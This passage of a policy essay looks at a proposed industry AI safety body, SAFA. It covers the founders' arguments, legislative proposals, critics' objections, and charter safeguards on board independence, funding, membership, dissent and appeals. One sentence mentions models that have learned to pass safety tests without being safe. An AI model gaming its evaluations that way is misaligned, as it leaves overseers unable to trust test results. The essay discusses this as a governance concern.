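The founders' best argument is that the government is not ready to do the work. By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had passed no new law in response and had no real enforcement. The White House had told the companies to agree among themselves first. If the companies had waited for Congress, their models would have kept improving with no common rules for testing them or reporting accidents.

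The companies' engineers also know things that officials do not, such as how a model behaved during training, where its safeguards failed, and which tests it has learned to pass without being safe. A standard written without their help could easily measure the wrong thing. Some of the working group's members have the same concern about CAISI's capacity to test frontier models.

This knowledge justifies giving developers a large part in designing tests, but not letting them decide how much danger is acceptable. An engineer can explain that a model helps a novice with one step of making a biological weapon, but has no special claim to decide whether the company should release it anyway, because that decision affects people who have no connection to the company. SAFA could let company experts write the tests and independent directors set the pass mark.

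The argument about delay is also stronger for some tasks than for others. Developers can agree on a common incident report today and replace it when a law takes effect. A privately written pass mark may be harder to replace, because companies will have designed their products around it and officials may adopt it to save time. SAFA's founders could reduce this risk by promising in its charter to hand over each task once a public agency can do it.

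They could fairly reply that they are not trying to avoid legislation. On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists them as mandatory risk assessments, independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

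Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

These requests did not satisfy the critics. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology and had supported Hassabis's plan in July, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sold a single family of models, but businesses that build many small custom models could not. For example, a process that costs $2 million a year would take 0.01% of annual revenue of $20 billion, but 10% of annual revenue of $20 million. Exemptions like those in Anthropic's June framework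 would address much of this objection.

Others thought the proposal too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

### Rules that would limit the founders' control

The founders could answer some of these objections in SAFA's charter. An independent majority on the board is the most familiar safeguard, and Hassabis included one in his proposal. Suppose SAFA had nine directors, four from developers and five from outside. The developers could not pass a rule alone, but if they voted together they would need to persuade only one independent director. If the charter also required a majority of the independent directors to agree, the developers would need to persuade three.

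Either version would prevent the founders from openly outvoting everyone else, but they could still choose agreeable outsiders, and they are already drawing up the lists of candidates. An outside panel could instead nominate the independent directors, who would serve fixed terms so that an unwelcome vote did not cost them their seats. The directors would still need their own technical staff, because people who meet a few times a year and rely on the developers for every explanation are unlikely to notice what the developers leave out.

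SAFA also needs money that a member cannot withdraw after an unfavourable finding. If the three founders paid equal shares, any one could remove a third of the budget by leaving. The founders could instead commit to pay for three years, as members of the Frontier Model Forum already must, and place the money in a reserve. If their commitments ended in different years, SAFA would never have to renegotiate with all three at once.

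Such an arrangement would stop a founder from pressuring SAFA by suddenly threatening to cut its funding. SAFA might still become more lenient as a renewal approached, and a founder could withhold something more valuable than money, such as access to unreleased models. Free computing power would create a similar problem. If SAFA ran its tests on Google's machines, for instance, it would depend on Google regardless of the funding agreement.

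Exclusion needs a different remedy. SAFA could publish its membership conditions, admit every developer that meets them, and explain any refusal in writing. It should also give a vote to any developer whose models it plans to evaluate. Otherwise, Meta or an open-model developer could cross SAFA's capability threshold and become subject to its standards without having a say in writing them.

Open membership criteria would prevent the founders from rejecting a competitor without explanation, but would not stop them from setting criteria that only large companies can afford to meet. Fees that rise with a company's revenue would help, as would letting small developers share the cost of an audit. Even then, a company such as Meta could meet every condition and still choose not to join because it prefers to oversee its own safety.

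Some disagreements will remain even if the membership is broad. SAFA could let directors and technical reviewers publish their reasons when they vote against a standard. Outsiders would then learn, for example, that two independent directors had wanted a stricter test that the developers opposed.

Published dissent would make capture easier to detect, but the majority could ignore it. Members might also speak less freely in meetings if they expected a critic to report the argument. SAFA could limit this by publishing the reasons for each vote and keeping the discussion private. It would also have to remove technical details that could help an attacker. An independent director should approve those cuts so the majority could not use security as an excuse to censor its critics.

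Finally, a developer that fails a test needs someone to appeal to. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, flaws in the tests probably caused some of the apparent failures. A panel with no ties to the developers could order a new test under fairer conditions. An evaluator that SAFA refuses to approve should also be able to appeal.

An appeals panel that has to apply SAFA's standards can correct an unfair decision but cannot easily correct an unfair standard. Appeals could also push SAFA towards leniency, because developers will appeal only when they fail. To balance this, SAFA could let outside researchers challenge a pass if they find evidence that the test missed a serious danger.
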